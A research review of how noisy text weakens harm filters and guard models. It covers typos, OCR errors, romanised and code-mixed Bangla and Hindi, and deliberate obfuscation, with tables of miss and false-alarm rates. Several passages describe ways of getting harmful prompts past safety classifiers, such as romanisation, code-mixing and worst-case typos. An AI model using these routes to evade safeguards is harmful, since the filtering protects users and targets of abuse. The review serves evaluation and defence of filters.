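| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Broken promises, clean | Broken promises, noisy |
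|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

An accuracy guarantee holds only if the loss of accuracy is smaller than the margin above the target. On clean English commands, Jev acted on more than 99% of cases and was right in 96.2% of them, 1.2 points above the target. Noise lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, and most of the thresholds failed. In a separate test on news headlines, typos lowered Jev's accuracy by only half a point, which could have been chance, but the guarantee still failed 20% of the time.

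Typos also changed decisions that had high scores. Brom and Li searched for the most damaging single typo in each of 200 Portuguese commands and changed Laya's decision in 27.5% of them. The decisions they could change with a few typos had a median probability of 0.9999 beforehand. In English, "open temperature" was classified as a weather request with a probability of 0.9993, while "open temprature" was classified as a music request with a probability of 0.33. Sending only borderline scores to a human reviewer would therefore miss vulnerable verdicts that have high scores.

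Neither Jev nor Laya was acting as a harm filter in these tests, and the commands were only a few words long, so each typo damaged a large part of the text. Longer posts may be less fragile. But a cap on the false positive rate (FPR) is a similar guarantee, and it can also fail on corrupted text if the developer checks it only on clean text. Even a rise in the FPR from 1% to 2% would double the number of people whose posts a platform wrongly flags.

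### Do larger models cope better?

Larger models usually cope better, though size is not the only thing that matters. Delaunay compared several decision models on 450 texts with typos in 20% of the longer words:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy on clean text | Decisions changed by typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.4 | 77.6% | 7.8% |
| Tev1 (small) | 0.8 | 73.6% | 16.0% |
| d1 | 3 | 92.4% | 13.6% |
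| Tev1 (large) | 4 | 94.7% | 8.0% |
| Nimble | 9 | 95.6% | 6.0% |
| Clef-Flash | 9 | 91.3% | 10.4% |

The two versions of Tev1 give the fairest comparison because they come from the same developer and the same family of base models. The larger one changed half as many decisions. The further fall to 6.0% for Nimble could be chance, since a rate of about 8% on 450 texts has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points. Clef-Flash is as large as Nimble and builds on the same family, but it changed more decisions than the large Tev1.

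Laya, the smallest model, seems to be an exception. Unlike the others, it reads each word together with the words on both sides, which may help it interpret typos. However, it was right on only 49% of the emergency-room notes, and a model that tends to give the same answer whatever the text says will rarely change its decisions. A low rate of changed decisions is reassuring only if most of the original decisions were right.

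In the experiment with one token per character, larger models also lost fewer points than smaller ones in the same family. Llama-3.1-8B lost 13.2 points and Llama-3.1-70B lost 5.3. But Qwen3-4B lost only 4.5, less than a Llama model more than 17 times its size, so what a model learns in training can matter as much as its size.

These results come from maths problems, medical notes and sentence pairs. Delaunay's audit also covers attempts to hijack an AI system's instructions, but only in text without typos, so it does not show whether larger harm filters resist noise better. If they do, live filters are at a disadvantage, because their developers tend to choose small models for speed.

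### Would a different input unit help?

If unfamiliar tokens are part of the problem, a classifier could read smaller units instead. A character-level model receives one character at a time, and a byte-level model receives the numbers between 0 and 255 that computers use to store text. In either case, a typo changes only one or two units, so "temprature" still shares ten letters in the right order with "temperature".

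Google rebuilt Perspective API along these lines in 2022, around a single multilingual model that reads bytes and learns how to group them. Google's researchers reported that the model beat others with a fixed vocabulary in tests that included disguised words and mixed languages. This is probably the most relevant evidence for small units, because the task was to detect toxic comments. But the evidence comes from the product's developers, and a new model differs from an old one in more than its input units.

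Small units do not remove every difficulty. In the version of "garden" with a Cyrillic "а", a byte-level model receives five familiar letters and two unfamiliar bytes. The bytes do not show that the Cyrillic letter looks like a Latin one, so the model has to learn this from examples. Zhuo and colleagues' results also suggest that large subword models can already process text one character at a time without much loss. Small models could not, and small units would probably help them most if they were trained on such input from the start.

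The main drawback of reading text character by character is longer input. An English token averages about four characters, so a message of 200 tokens becomes about 800 characters. Most language models compare every unit with every other unit, and that part of the work grows sixteenfold. Grouping characters inside the model, as Perspective API does, reduces this work. Some scripts also need more bytes per character. The Hindi word "accha" takes 5 bytes in Latin letters but 15 in Devanagari, its usual script, so a purely byte-level filter would be slower for Hindi written in Devanagari.

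A more radical solution is to read the text as an image. *PHD* (Borenstein, Rust and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for historical documents that works directly from the scan, without OCR. The model divides a piece of a page into a 23 × 23 grid of small squares and learns by filling in hidden squares. Most of its training pages were artificial scans made from modern text, with blurring, speckles and ink showing through from the other side. The rest were real Caribbean newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries.

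The team compared it with BERT, a widely used subword model, and PIXEL, an earlier model that turns digital text into a clean image and reads the image. The scores are averages over nine standard tests of language understanding. For noisy scans, BERT and PIXEL worked from OCR output, and both had been trained on such output.

| Model | Clean | Noisy scans | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, reads subword tokens | 80.0 | 69.2 | 10.8 |
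| PIXEL, reads an image of the text | 74.1 | 68.5 | 5.6 |
| PHD, reads the scan | 67.9 | 67.2 | 0.7 |

Noise hardly affected PHD, but PHD scored so much lower without it that BERT still did slightly better on noisy scans. These are averages, and the results differed widely between tasks. PHD was much better than BERT at judging how similar two sentences are (80.4 against 68.4) and much worse at judging whether a sentence is grammatical (15.1 against 39.7). Neither task is close to harm detection. The closest was deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, where PHD scored 83.9 and BERT 85.5.

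PHD was a small model with limited training, so a larger one might close the gap, but Borenstein and colleagues did not test PHD on harmful text. Its advantage is that it avoids OCR errors by working from the scanned page, where "burn" still has an "r" and an "n" even if OCR software misreads them. This works only where the scan is still available, and many text collections keep only the OCR output. Turning that output back into an image, as PIXEL does, would make a Cyrillic "а" look like a Latin one again, but it could not turn "bum" back into "burn".

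## How badly do scanning errors affect harm filters?

Scanning errors almost certainly make harm filters less accurate, but it is unclear by how much. The best-known evidence comes from historical texts, where scanning errors occur together with old-fashioned language. In cleaner experiments on speech transcripts and memes, the loss ranged from almost nothing to about 10%.

### False alarms on old texts

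When Arnett and colleagues ran a web-trained toxicity classifier on Common Corpus, many of the highest-scoring texts were harmless by the team's own standards. On a scale from 0 to 1, a newspaper report of a man killing his mother and a Bible passage about food and tithes both scored 0.99. A French description of church bells, full of capital letters and garbled accents, scored 0.97.

Only the French text shows obvious character damage, and a scanner may not have caused it. The "È" in the name "Bellière" appears as "Ã^", which typically happens when software reads a file with the wrong character encoding. The text is also mostly in capitals and quotes inscriptions from the 1740s and 1750s. Any of these features could have raised the score.

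Arnett and colleagues give no rates, so it is unclear how often harmless texts score this highly. Pleias, the company behind Common Corpus, writes in its announcement of the project, *Detoxifying the Commons*, that existing classifiers "work very poorly" on the collection. It attributes this to the mixture of languages, the age of the texts and the OCR errors, but does not measure the effect of any of them.

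### A classifier for scanned texts

The team took two million text samples from 13 collections in nine languages to build its own classifier, Celadon. It ran OCRonos, a language model that corrects OCR errors, on the scanned collections. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model, then graded each sample from 0 to 3 for five kinds of harm. Most samples were harmless, so the team left out many of them and trained Celadon on about 640,000. Celadon grades 100,000 samples in five minutes, while Llama takes almost three and a half hours.

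If a text's five grades add up to 7 or more, a language model checks the text and rewrites whatever is harmful. If they add up to 4–6, or if the text has a single grade of 3 and no other harm, a language model adds a content warning. Every other text stays as it is. Pleias rewrote only about 1% of its data.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of Celadon because most kinds of harm are rare. For bias about disability, Celadon gave the same grade as Llama to 98.5% of the test samples, but a classifier that always answered 0 would have reached 98.0%. Arnett and colleagues therefore also report a weighted accuracy, the average of the accuracies for grades 0, 1, 2 and 3. That classifier would get 25% on this measure.

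The table shows Celadon's weighted accuracy and two error rates, calculated from the team's published counts. A text counts as harmful here if Llama graded it 1 or higher.

| Kind of harm | Weighted accuracy | Harmless texts that Celadon graded above 0 | Harmful texts that Celadon graded 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 73.4% | 2.3% | 23.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 71.4% | 2.3% | 25.3% |
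| Religion | 72.9% | 3.9% | 15.7% |
| Disability | 69.7% | 0.7% | 38.5% |
| Violence | 74.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |

Celadon missed some of the worst texts as well as borderline ones. Llama gave 2,565 test samples the top grade for racial bias, and Celadon gave 544 of these, about a fifth, a grade of 0. Some of the disagreements may have been Llama's mistakes.

### Why Celadon's errors cannot be blamed on scanning

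These error rates do not show how much damage OCR noise does, because the "right" answers come from Llama, which read the same imperfect text as Celadon. If a scanning error hid a slur from both models, both would score the text 0, and the test would count Celadon's score as correct.

To check the models' grades, the team graded only 15 passages by hand, and they chose Llama because its grades seemed closest to their own. They published two detailed comparisons. In one, Llama matched the human grades exactly. In the other, on a newspaper report of a fight in a shop, Llama gave a 3 for race and a 2 for violence, while the human grade was 0 for both. The paper also gives two different human grades for that report's bias about origin, 0 in one place and 2 in another.

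The correction step may also have added modern machine-written text to the examples of harm in old newspapers that Celadon was trained on. The team published ten samples with top grades from Llama, all supposedly from old American newspapers. One describes a man who was "radicalized online" and recruits people through social media. Another begins as an old religious oath and ends with a chatbot's refusal to fulfil a request. A language model evidently wrote at least part of both. OCRonos is a likely source, because *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports that it sometimes rewrites badly damaged text instead of just correcting it.

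The most basic difficulty is that older pages tend to have more scanning errors. A page from 1850 may have scanning errors, archaic words and attitudes that few modern writers would express. The team did not compare a classifier's scores on the same page with and without scanning errors, so it could not tell which of these features caused a wrong score.

### What Common Corpus does now

Common Corpus has grown to about two trillion tokens. Its developers have built two tools to measure scanning damage. OCRoscope is fast and looks for short sequences that language-identification software does not recognise. OCRerror, a language model that labels individual errors, is slower but more accurate. OCRonos repairs damaged text, and Celadon looks for harmful content in the public-domain collections.

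Langlais and colleagues do not report how much text Celadon flagged, how much harm it missed, or whether its grades depend on scan quality. Celadon was probably trained on about 640,000 samples, the figure given earlier, because Arnett and colleagues break that number down by grade. Langlais and colleagues give two million, which is the size of the whole labelled collection.

The developers now have the tools to give each document a damage score and a harm grade, then check whether badly scanned documents get unusual grades. Comparing issues of the same newspaper from the same decade would remove much of the effect of age, but not all of it, since a newspaper's worst scans may come from particular years or sections.

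### A citation that does not support the claim

Arnett and colleagues state that OCR errors make toxicity classification less accurate and that toxicity classifiers do badly on historical text. They cite *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues, 2023) for both claims, but that study did not use a toxicity classifier. It examined how Caribbean newspapers of the 18th and 19th centuries wrote about race and gender, using word associations and a list of words rated for qualities such as dominance.

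Some of the same researchers published *PHD* in the same year, but they did not test it on harmful text either, so a mix-up with it would not explain the citation. Both claims may well be true, but they need other evidence.

Borenstein and colleagues ran one relevant test, on word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the list from the words that appear near that word, so words with similar uses get similar lists. The team trained embeddings on the scanned newspapers and picked 110 common misspellings, such as "houfe" for "house" and "sngar" for "sugar". For each misspelling, they checked whether the correct word was among the five words with the most similar lists.

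| Unit | Misspellings in the vocabulary | Misspellings with the correct word nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 74% | 64% |
| Subword tokens | 94% | 37–41% |

The whole-word figures are for the version that the team chose for its main analysis. That version did better even though its vocabulary contained fewer of the misspellings. A model can therefore learn what a common scanning error means if it sees the error often enough in training. A classifier trained on clean text can't learn the errors this way. The test covered only frequent errors, and rare ones are harder to learn.

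The amount of noise also seems to matter. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (Borenstein, 2024) compares this study with one on extracting events from newspaper adverts that had few OCR errors. Existing language models worked well on the cleaner adverts, but the noisier newspapers needed specially adapted methods. The two studies had different tasks, so noise may not be the only reason for the difference. Harm filters may well also work on text with light scanning damage and fail when the damage is heavy.

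### Speech transcripts

Speech recognition offers a better-controlled comparison. It turns sound into text much as OCR turns images into text, and its mistakes can affect a filter that reads the transcript. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) tested toxicity classifiers on 1,954 short audio clips in English and Spanish. Three of the classifiers, a word list and two neural networks, used only the automatic transcripts.

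Annotators listened to the clips and corrected the transcripts, 21% of which contained mistakes. The team then reran the three classifiers on the corrected versions. The speaker, the topic and the toxicity label stayed the same, so any change in the results came from the transcription errors. The work on historical texts lacks this comparison.

The classifiers' F1 scores rose only slightly with the corrected transcripts. The false positive rate on clips that mention a social group, such as women or Muslims, hardly changed. Bell and colleagues conclude that these false alarms come mainly from the classifiers and that better transcription is unlikely to remove them. They did no significance tests, so the small rise in F1 could be due to chance.

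The effect on the incorrect transcripts may also be larger than the overall result. About 79% of transcripts needed no correction, so their scores could not change. If correcting the other 21% raised a classifier's detection rate on the toxic clips among them by 10 percentage points, its rate on all toxic clips would rise by only about 2 points, assuming transcription mistakes were equally common in toxic and harmless clips. Separate results for the incorrect transcripts would have been more informative.

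Speech-recognition errors are only a rough guide to OCR errors, because a speech recogniser usually produces real words even when it is wrong, while OCR software also produces strings such as "sngar". Bell and colleagues warn that better transcription might help more in languages where speech recognition is less accurate than it is in English and Spanish.

### Hateful memes

Filters need OCR to extract the words from memes. In *HateProof*, Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023) tested three classifiers that combine a meme's image with text extracted by Google's OCR service. In part of the study, they degraded only the area of the image that contained the text, using two methods. Testing each classifier with both methods gave six results for each of three test sets.

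The results are changes in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes:

| Test set | Memes tested | Largest drop | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme (Covid-19 and US politics) | 354 | 10.0% | 2.8% gain |
| MAMI (misogyny) | 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.1% drop |
| FBHM (mixed topics) | 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.6% gain |

One kind of damage caused all three of the larger drops on HarMeme, which ranged from 5% to 10%. The other kind changed scores by less than 4% in either direction. Damaged text probably did not help a classifier, and with only 354 memes, a gain of 2.8% could easily be chance. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the training data already contained similar damage.

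The team did not measure how many characters the OCR service got wrong. The small changes on MAMI and FBHM could mean that the service still read the text correctly, or that it made many errors and the classifiers relied on the rest of the image. The classifiers also saw the altered image, so even the 10% drop may not be entirely due to OCR errors.

BERT lost an average of 10.8 points on noisy scans in the PHD tests, which is a rough guide to the effect of scanning errors on ordinary text. None of the tests involved detecting harm.

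### How could researchers measure the effect?

None of these studies varied the character error rate (CER) and measured how a harm classifier's false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR) changed. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would start with error-free texts, both modern and historical, that people had labelled as harmful or harmless. They would print and scan each text at several quality levels, or create artificial scans as Namysl and colleagues did, and then run OCR software on the images.

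They would choose scan qualities that gave average CERs of, for instance, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Every text would appear at every level, so differences in topic or age could not explain a change in the filters' error rates. The labels would also stay the same, since they would describe the correct text.

Including both modern and historical texts would separate the effect of noise from the effect of age. Suppose that a web-trained classifier had these false positive rates (the numbers are invented):

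| | Correct text | OCR output |
|---|---|---|
| Modern texts | 1% | 3% |
| Historical texts | 9% | 15% |

Suppose a filter's error rate is 14 percentage points higher on scanned historical texts than on correct modern ones, with 8 points due to the historical language and 6 to OCR errors. Someone who compared only these two sets of texts might blame the scanner for the whole increase. If the same scanner added only 2 points on modern texts, better OCR would help much less than a classifier that understood old texts.

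The researchers would need to report both error rates at the old threshold and at a new one. Changing the threshold would solve the problem if noise raised every score by the same amount, but not if it lowered the scores of harmful texts and raised those of harmless ones.

Scanning errors would probably make a keyword filter miss harmful texts more often than flag harmless ones, because an error is much more likely to destroy a blocked word than to create one. A classifier could make both mistakes, since an unfamiliar string might hide a threat or be mistaken for one.

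The test would need many harmless texts. With 1,000 of them, an FPR of 1% means ten false positives, and chance could easily make that five or fifteen. Comparing the same texts before and after scanning would help, because the researchers could count the verdicts that changed.

Testing random character errors at the same CER would also be useful, because they could affect filters quite differently from real scanning errors. If the two effects were close, developers could test their filters on any labelled dataset by adding random errors, without printing or scanning a page.

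## How badly do transliteration and mixed scripts affect harm filters?

Writing a harmful prompt in Latin letters instead of its usual script can double a filter's chance of missing it. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested three guard models on the same prompts in both forms. Two missed about 30% of the harmful prompts in Bangla script and over 60% in Latin letters. The third missed somewhat fewer in Latin letters but flagged 20 times as many harmless prompts. Mixing two languages in one sentence had a much smaller effect.

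### Why romanised words have no fixed spelling

Schools do not teach a standard way to write Hindi, Bangla or Arabic in Latin letters, so people spell by ear. Sharma, Kabra and Jain (2021), in *Ceasing hate with MoH*, count 33 consonants and 13 vowels in Devanagari, compared with 21 and 5 in the Latin alphabet. Several Hindi letters therefore share one Latin letter, and writers deal with the shortage in different ways:

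| Hindi word | Meaning | Spellings in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| नमस्ते | hello | namaste, namastey, namste, numuste |
| हाँ | yes | haan, haa, ha |
| मौसम | weather | mausam, mosam |

Mamta, Ahmad and Ekbal (2023) give the spellings of "yes" in *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* and attribute such differences to dialect, accent and region. Bangla writers use "s" for several consonants and usually don't show whether a vowel is long or short. Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels, so each writer has to choose letters for them when transliterating.

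Knight and Graehl's chain of channels suits this kind of writing because it passes through sound. If x is the word in its usual script, s a pronunciation and y the Latin spelling, then

P(y|x) = Σ P(s|x) P(y|s)

The sum runs over all pronunciations. Accent affects the first factor and spelling habits affect the second. Suppose everyone pronounces नमस्ते the same way, 85% of writers use "a" for the middle vowel, and 80% end the word in "e" (both figures are invented). If the two choices are independent, 68% of writers type "namaste", and a word list with only that spelling misses the other 32%. In practice the choices are correlated because each writer has consistent habits.

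### Script and language are separate choices

Code-mixing means using two languages in one sentence. It often occurs together with transliteration, but either can occur alone. All four of these sentences mean "The weather is good":

| | Hindi only | Hindi and English |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi words in Devanagari | मौसम अच्छा है | weather अच्छा है |
| Hindi words in Latin letters | mausam accha hai | weather accha hai |

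Most people who transliterate or mix scripts are not trying to evade filters. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of Indians type their languages in Latin letters. *Script Gap* (2025) describes an Indian maternal health organisation with 41 million patients, where 56% of messages are romanised. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) notes that people who mix Hindi and English in casual messages mostly use Latin letters for both. Arabic speakers also use Latin letters. For *Offensive Language Detection in Under-resourced Algerian Dialectal Arabic Language* (2022), Boucherit and Abainia collected over 8,700 Facebook comments that use both Arabic and Latin letters and mix in Berber, French and English.

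### Early tests on Hindi hate speech

Das, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *HateCheckHIn*, wrote 1,130 hateful test sentences in six combinations of script and language. They tested Perspective API in December 2021. They also tested two versions of mBERT, a multilingual relative of BERT, one trained on Hindi posts from the HASOC dataset and the other on Hindi posts from CONSTRAINT. The table shows the percentage of hateful sentences each model caught. For comparison, the first row covers 3,338 hateful sentences in ordinary Devanagari Hindi.

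| Form of the sentence | mBERT (HASOC) | mBERT (CONSTRAINT) | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | 69.1 | 53.5 | 69.7 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0 | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Hindi in Latin letters, slur in Devanagari | 0.0 | 58.8 | 9.4 |
| Hindi in Devanagari, slur in Latin letters | 32.5 | 34.4 | 19.4 |
| English in Devanagari | 12.6 | 1.1 | 23.7 |
| English, plus Hindi in Devanagari | 49.3 | 46.7 | 66.0 |
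| English, plus Hindi in Latin letters | 5.0 | 65.0 | 46.3 |

The HASOC model caught none of the 470 sentences that were wholly or mostly in romanised Hindi. It flagged two-thirds of the harmless Devanagari sentences in the same test suite, so a general tendency to flag too little does not explain the misses. It may have learned to associate hate with the Devanagari script itself.

The CONSTRAINT model seems to have coped with romanised Hindi, but the six new categories contain only hateful sentences, so they can't be used to measure false positives. A model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The CONSTRAINT model flagged 38% of harmless Devanagari sentences, so some of its success on romanised hate may have come from indiscriminate flagging.

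The categories also differ in content, which makes some of the drops look larger than they are. Perspective API caught only 19.4% of the Devanagari sentences with a slur in Latin letters, but it caught only 31.8% when the slur was also in Devanagari. The two mBERT models were bad at recognising slurs in either script, and caught almost as many of the sentences with the slur in Latin letters as with it in Devanagari.

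These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate the rebuilt Perspective API and most developers have moved on from mBERT.

### Current guard models

Kabir and colleagues' test is better controlled, because every prompt appears in all three versions. They took 1,351 harmful and 698 harmless Bangla prompts, had a language model romanise them, and made a third version by replacing about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The first three models in the table are guard models, and the others are general-purpose models instructed to classify the prompts. All figures are percentages.

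| Model | Missed, Bangla script | Missed, code-mixed | Missed, romanised | False alarms, Bangla script | False alarms, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 1.0 | 19.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Command A+ | 49.4 | 58.0 | 87.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
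| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Llama Guard 3 caught more harmful Bangla prompts in Latin letters than in Bangla script, but only because it flagged more prompts of both kinds, harmful and harmless. The gap between the share of harmful prompts it flagged and the share of harmless ones shrank from 42 percentage points to 28. Gemma 4 31B's results hardly changed, so a model can handle romanised Bangla about as well as Bangla script. However, Gemma missed nearly half of the harmful prompts in both.

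The miss rates look alarming even in Bangla script, partly because "harmful" here includes insulting prompts that do not ask for dangerous help, which some guard models may not aim to block. But IndicGuard also caught fewer of the most serious requests when they were romanised: 48.5%, compared with 83.6% in Bangla script. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that the guard judged about 84% of Hindi prompts correctly, so a developer reading it would not have expected this drop.

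A harmful prompt that gets past the filter does the most damage if the assistant understands it. With IndicGuard as the filter, GPT-4.1 mini complied with 17.4% of the more serious requests in Bangla script and 33.8% in Latin letters. Command A+'s rate fell from 16.8% to 10.6%, probably because it often failed to understand romanised Bangla. These rates are rough because the two AI judges agreed only 48% of the time on whether an answer complied, and a third model settled the disagreements.

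Kabir and colleagues also trained their own small classifier on Bangla script alone. Its macro-F1 across four severity levels was 87.2 on Bangla script and 39.4 on romanised prompts. When they trained it on romanised prompts alone, it scored 80.2 on those and 44.7 on Bangla script. Most of the loss therefore came from testing classifiers on a script they had not been trained on, and romanised text is not much harder to classify in itself.

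Nobody checked the machine-made romanised prompts, which probably have more regular spelling than real messages. The guard models might miss more harmful prompts from real users, or fewer if the models saw a lot of human-written romanised text in training. The code-mixed prompts are even less realistic because they are often ungrammatical and keep the remaining Bangla words in Bangla script, whereas people often write the whole sentence in Latin letters.

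*Indi-RomCoM* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested scored below 50% at detecting toxicity in romanised mixtures of Indian languages and English. In a different task, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, *Script Gap* found that performance fell by an average of 8.6% on romanised messages. The models often described the symptoms correctly in their written reasoning but still chose the wrong category, so improving a filter's comprehension alone may not correct its decisions.

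By contrast, *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) found that models gave more stable verdicts on Urdu in Latin letters than on Urdu in its usual script, perhaps because romanised Urdu shares more words and tokens with English. This is weaker evidence than the paired test on Bangla, because the texts in the two scripts came from different datasets, only one of which was romanised, and a stable verdict can be consistently wrong.

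### When a filter rarely flags anything

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, studied code-mixing in prompts for image generators. People in Ghana, Nigeria and India wrote prompts that led to harmful images, in whatever mixture of languages they liked. The team translated the non-English parts of the code-mixed prompts into English and ran two filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API, on both versions:

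| Verdict | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Flagged only in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Flagged only when code-mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Flagged in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

Of the prompts ShieldGemma flagged in English, 39% passed when code-mixed, compared with 25% for Perspective API. ShieldGemma's flip rate, the share of all prompts that lost their flag, was only 2.13%, but that is because it flagged just 5.46% of the English versions and a prompt can lose a flag only if it had one.

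Code-mixing can get individual prompts past safety filters, as Rastogi and colleagues conclude, but it did not make either filter they tested much more lenient overall. ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of prompts in English and 4.90% when code-mixed, while Perspective API flagged 20.93% in English and 20.63% when code-mixed. Nearly as many prompts gained a flag as lost one. Some verdicts might flip after any change of wording, which the team could have measured by replacing English words with English synonyms.

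The flips also don't show which verdict was right. The organisers had encouraged prompts that looked harmless as text but produced harmful images, so "safe" was often a reasonable verdict on the words alone. In one flip that looks like a false alarm, a filter flagged a request for a picture of a man holding "igiya", the Hausa word for rope, but passed it when the word was "rope". Hausa speakers usually write in Latin letters, so this example involves a change of language, not script.

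### Transliterating back

A filter can convert romanised words to their native script and then classify the result, which is a correction-first pipeline. Sharma and colleagues built one for Hindi, called MoH, for "Map Only Hindi". It works in four steps:

1. Look up each word in English and Hindi spelling checkers and in a list of 72,635 romanised Hindi words with their Devanagari spellings.
2. If a word could belong to either language, choose the one in which it is more frequent. "Tum", for example, means "you" in Hindi and is also an informal English word for the stomach.
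3. If a word is in none of these sources, find the most similar romanised word in the list and accept it if the similarity is above 0.70.
4. Replace the romanised Hindi words with Devanagari and leave the English words alone.

In a manual check, the pipeline converted 91% of words correctly with the third step's threshold set at 0.70, compared with 76% at 0.60 and 68% at 0.80. A lower threshold turned the name "Tom" into "tum", and a higher one rejected genuine variants.

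Similarity here depends on the number of edits, which is a crude model of spelling errors. Sharma and colleagues point out that people write "mosam" for "mausam" but would never write "rausom", even though both are two edits away. An error model based on pronunciation would treat "mosam" as far more likely than "rausom".

Character-level conversion needs no word list, but it made more damaging mistakes. Hindi has two letters that both become "t" in Latin script, and choosing the wrong one turns "tamatar" (tomato) into a non-word. Indic-Trans, the converter the team tested, also rewrote English words such as "journalist" in Devanagari. The table compares the methods on 4,575 tweets, with MuRIL as the classifier each time.

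| Conversion method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Indic-Trans on every word | 0.69 |
| The same, with swear words from the list | 0.70 |
| The same, leaving English words alone | 0.81 |
| MoH | 0.85 |

Most of the improvement came from leaving English words unchanged, so identifying a word's language may matter more than converting the word perfectly.

The benefit of conversion over doing nothing is less clear. Sharma and colleagues report a 15% gain over an earlier team's mBERT on unconverted posts, but they used MoH with MuRIL, a different model trained specifically on Indian languages. With mBERT, MoH raised the F1 score from 0.62 to 0.66. Sharma and colleagues did not run MuRIL on unconverted posts, where it might have needed little help because its original training included romanised text.

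The word list's main sources, song lyrics and crowdsourced pairs, contained no Hindi swear words, a gap that matters especially for harm filters. The team had to add these words. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) found that newer conversion models also made more character errors on inputs of fewer than five words, which give little context for settling an ambiguous spelling.

### Matching words by sound

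Another approach leaves the text unchanged and gives the classifier a code for how each word sounds. Mamta and colleagues used Soundex, an old method for matching names in census records. It keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and replaces each remaining consonant with a digit that stands for a group of similar sounds. "Acha", "achha" and "acchha" all become A200, and the four spellings of "namaste" in the table above all become N523.

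The codes are too coarse to use alone. The Hindi word "yar" (friend) and the English "year" share the code Y600, while "haan" and "ha", which both mean "yes", get different codes because only one has an "n". Mamta and colleagues therefore gave BERT the original words as well as the codes and trained it to fill in hidden words and codes from the rest of the sentence. They then tested it on offensive posts in Hindi and English, first as written and then with words respelt by sound until the verdict changed or the options ran out:

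| Version of BERT | Accuracy, original posts | Accuracy, respelt posts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.1% | 49.1% |
| Extra training on Hindi-English text | 88.3% | 53.5% |
| The same, with codes after the sentence | 88.3% | 68.8% |
| The same, with a code after each word | 88.9% | 66.3% |

On ordinary posts, almost all of the gain came from the extra training text. The Soundex codes helped much more with respelt posts, but that test favoured them because Soundex is designed to ignore many spelling differences between words that sound alike. The respelling also changed about half the words in each post, far more than most people would change. Sound codes look more useful against deliberate respelling than for everyday romanised text. Soundex also ignores digits, so it reduces "W8" (wait) to W, and it cannot encode Bangla or Devanagari letters.

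### Who bears the false positives?

People who always write this way are most at risk, because filters would probably block their harmless messages again and again. In the Bangla test, most of the harmless prompts were customer complaints, such as one asking how to request a seller's help with a product that did not last. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 7 of the 698 harmless prompts in Bangla script and about 138 in Latin letters.

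An overall false positive rate can easily hide this. Suppose 1% of a platform's harmless messages are in romanised Bangla, and its filter wrongly flags 19.8% of those and 1% of all others. The overall rate is 1.19%, barely above the 1% it would be without the problem. To find the problem, the platform has to measure false positives separately for each language and script, using messages that real people wrote.

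IndicGuard erred in the other direction. It flagged fewer harmless prompts when they were romanised, but missed twice as many harmful ones. On a social platform, those misses would harm the targets of abuse, who often write the same language in the same way as their abusers. A higher threshold for flagging romanised text would protect people like the customers in the Bangla test, but it would leave the targets of abuse with even less protection.

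## How badly does deliberate obfuscation affect harm filters?

Obfuscation can make a guard model miss many harmful requests it would otherwise catch. In a test of 15 systems, one popular guard model missed 1% of dangerous requests in normal spelling and 20% when the researchers used the most effective typo for each request. A few models missed almost nothing, but they also flagged nearly every harmless request written with digits and symbols in place of letters.

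Most disguises that alter characters fall into four classes. Typos drop, add, replace or swap letters. Spacing changes put gaps or punctuation inside words, or run words together. Look-alikes replace a letter with a character of similar shape, such as a digit or a letter from another alphabet. Sound-based spelling changes the letters but keeps the pronunciation, as in "nite" for "night".

### What has changed since 2017

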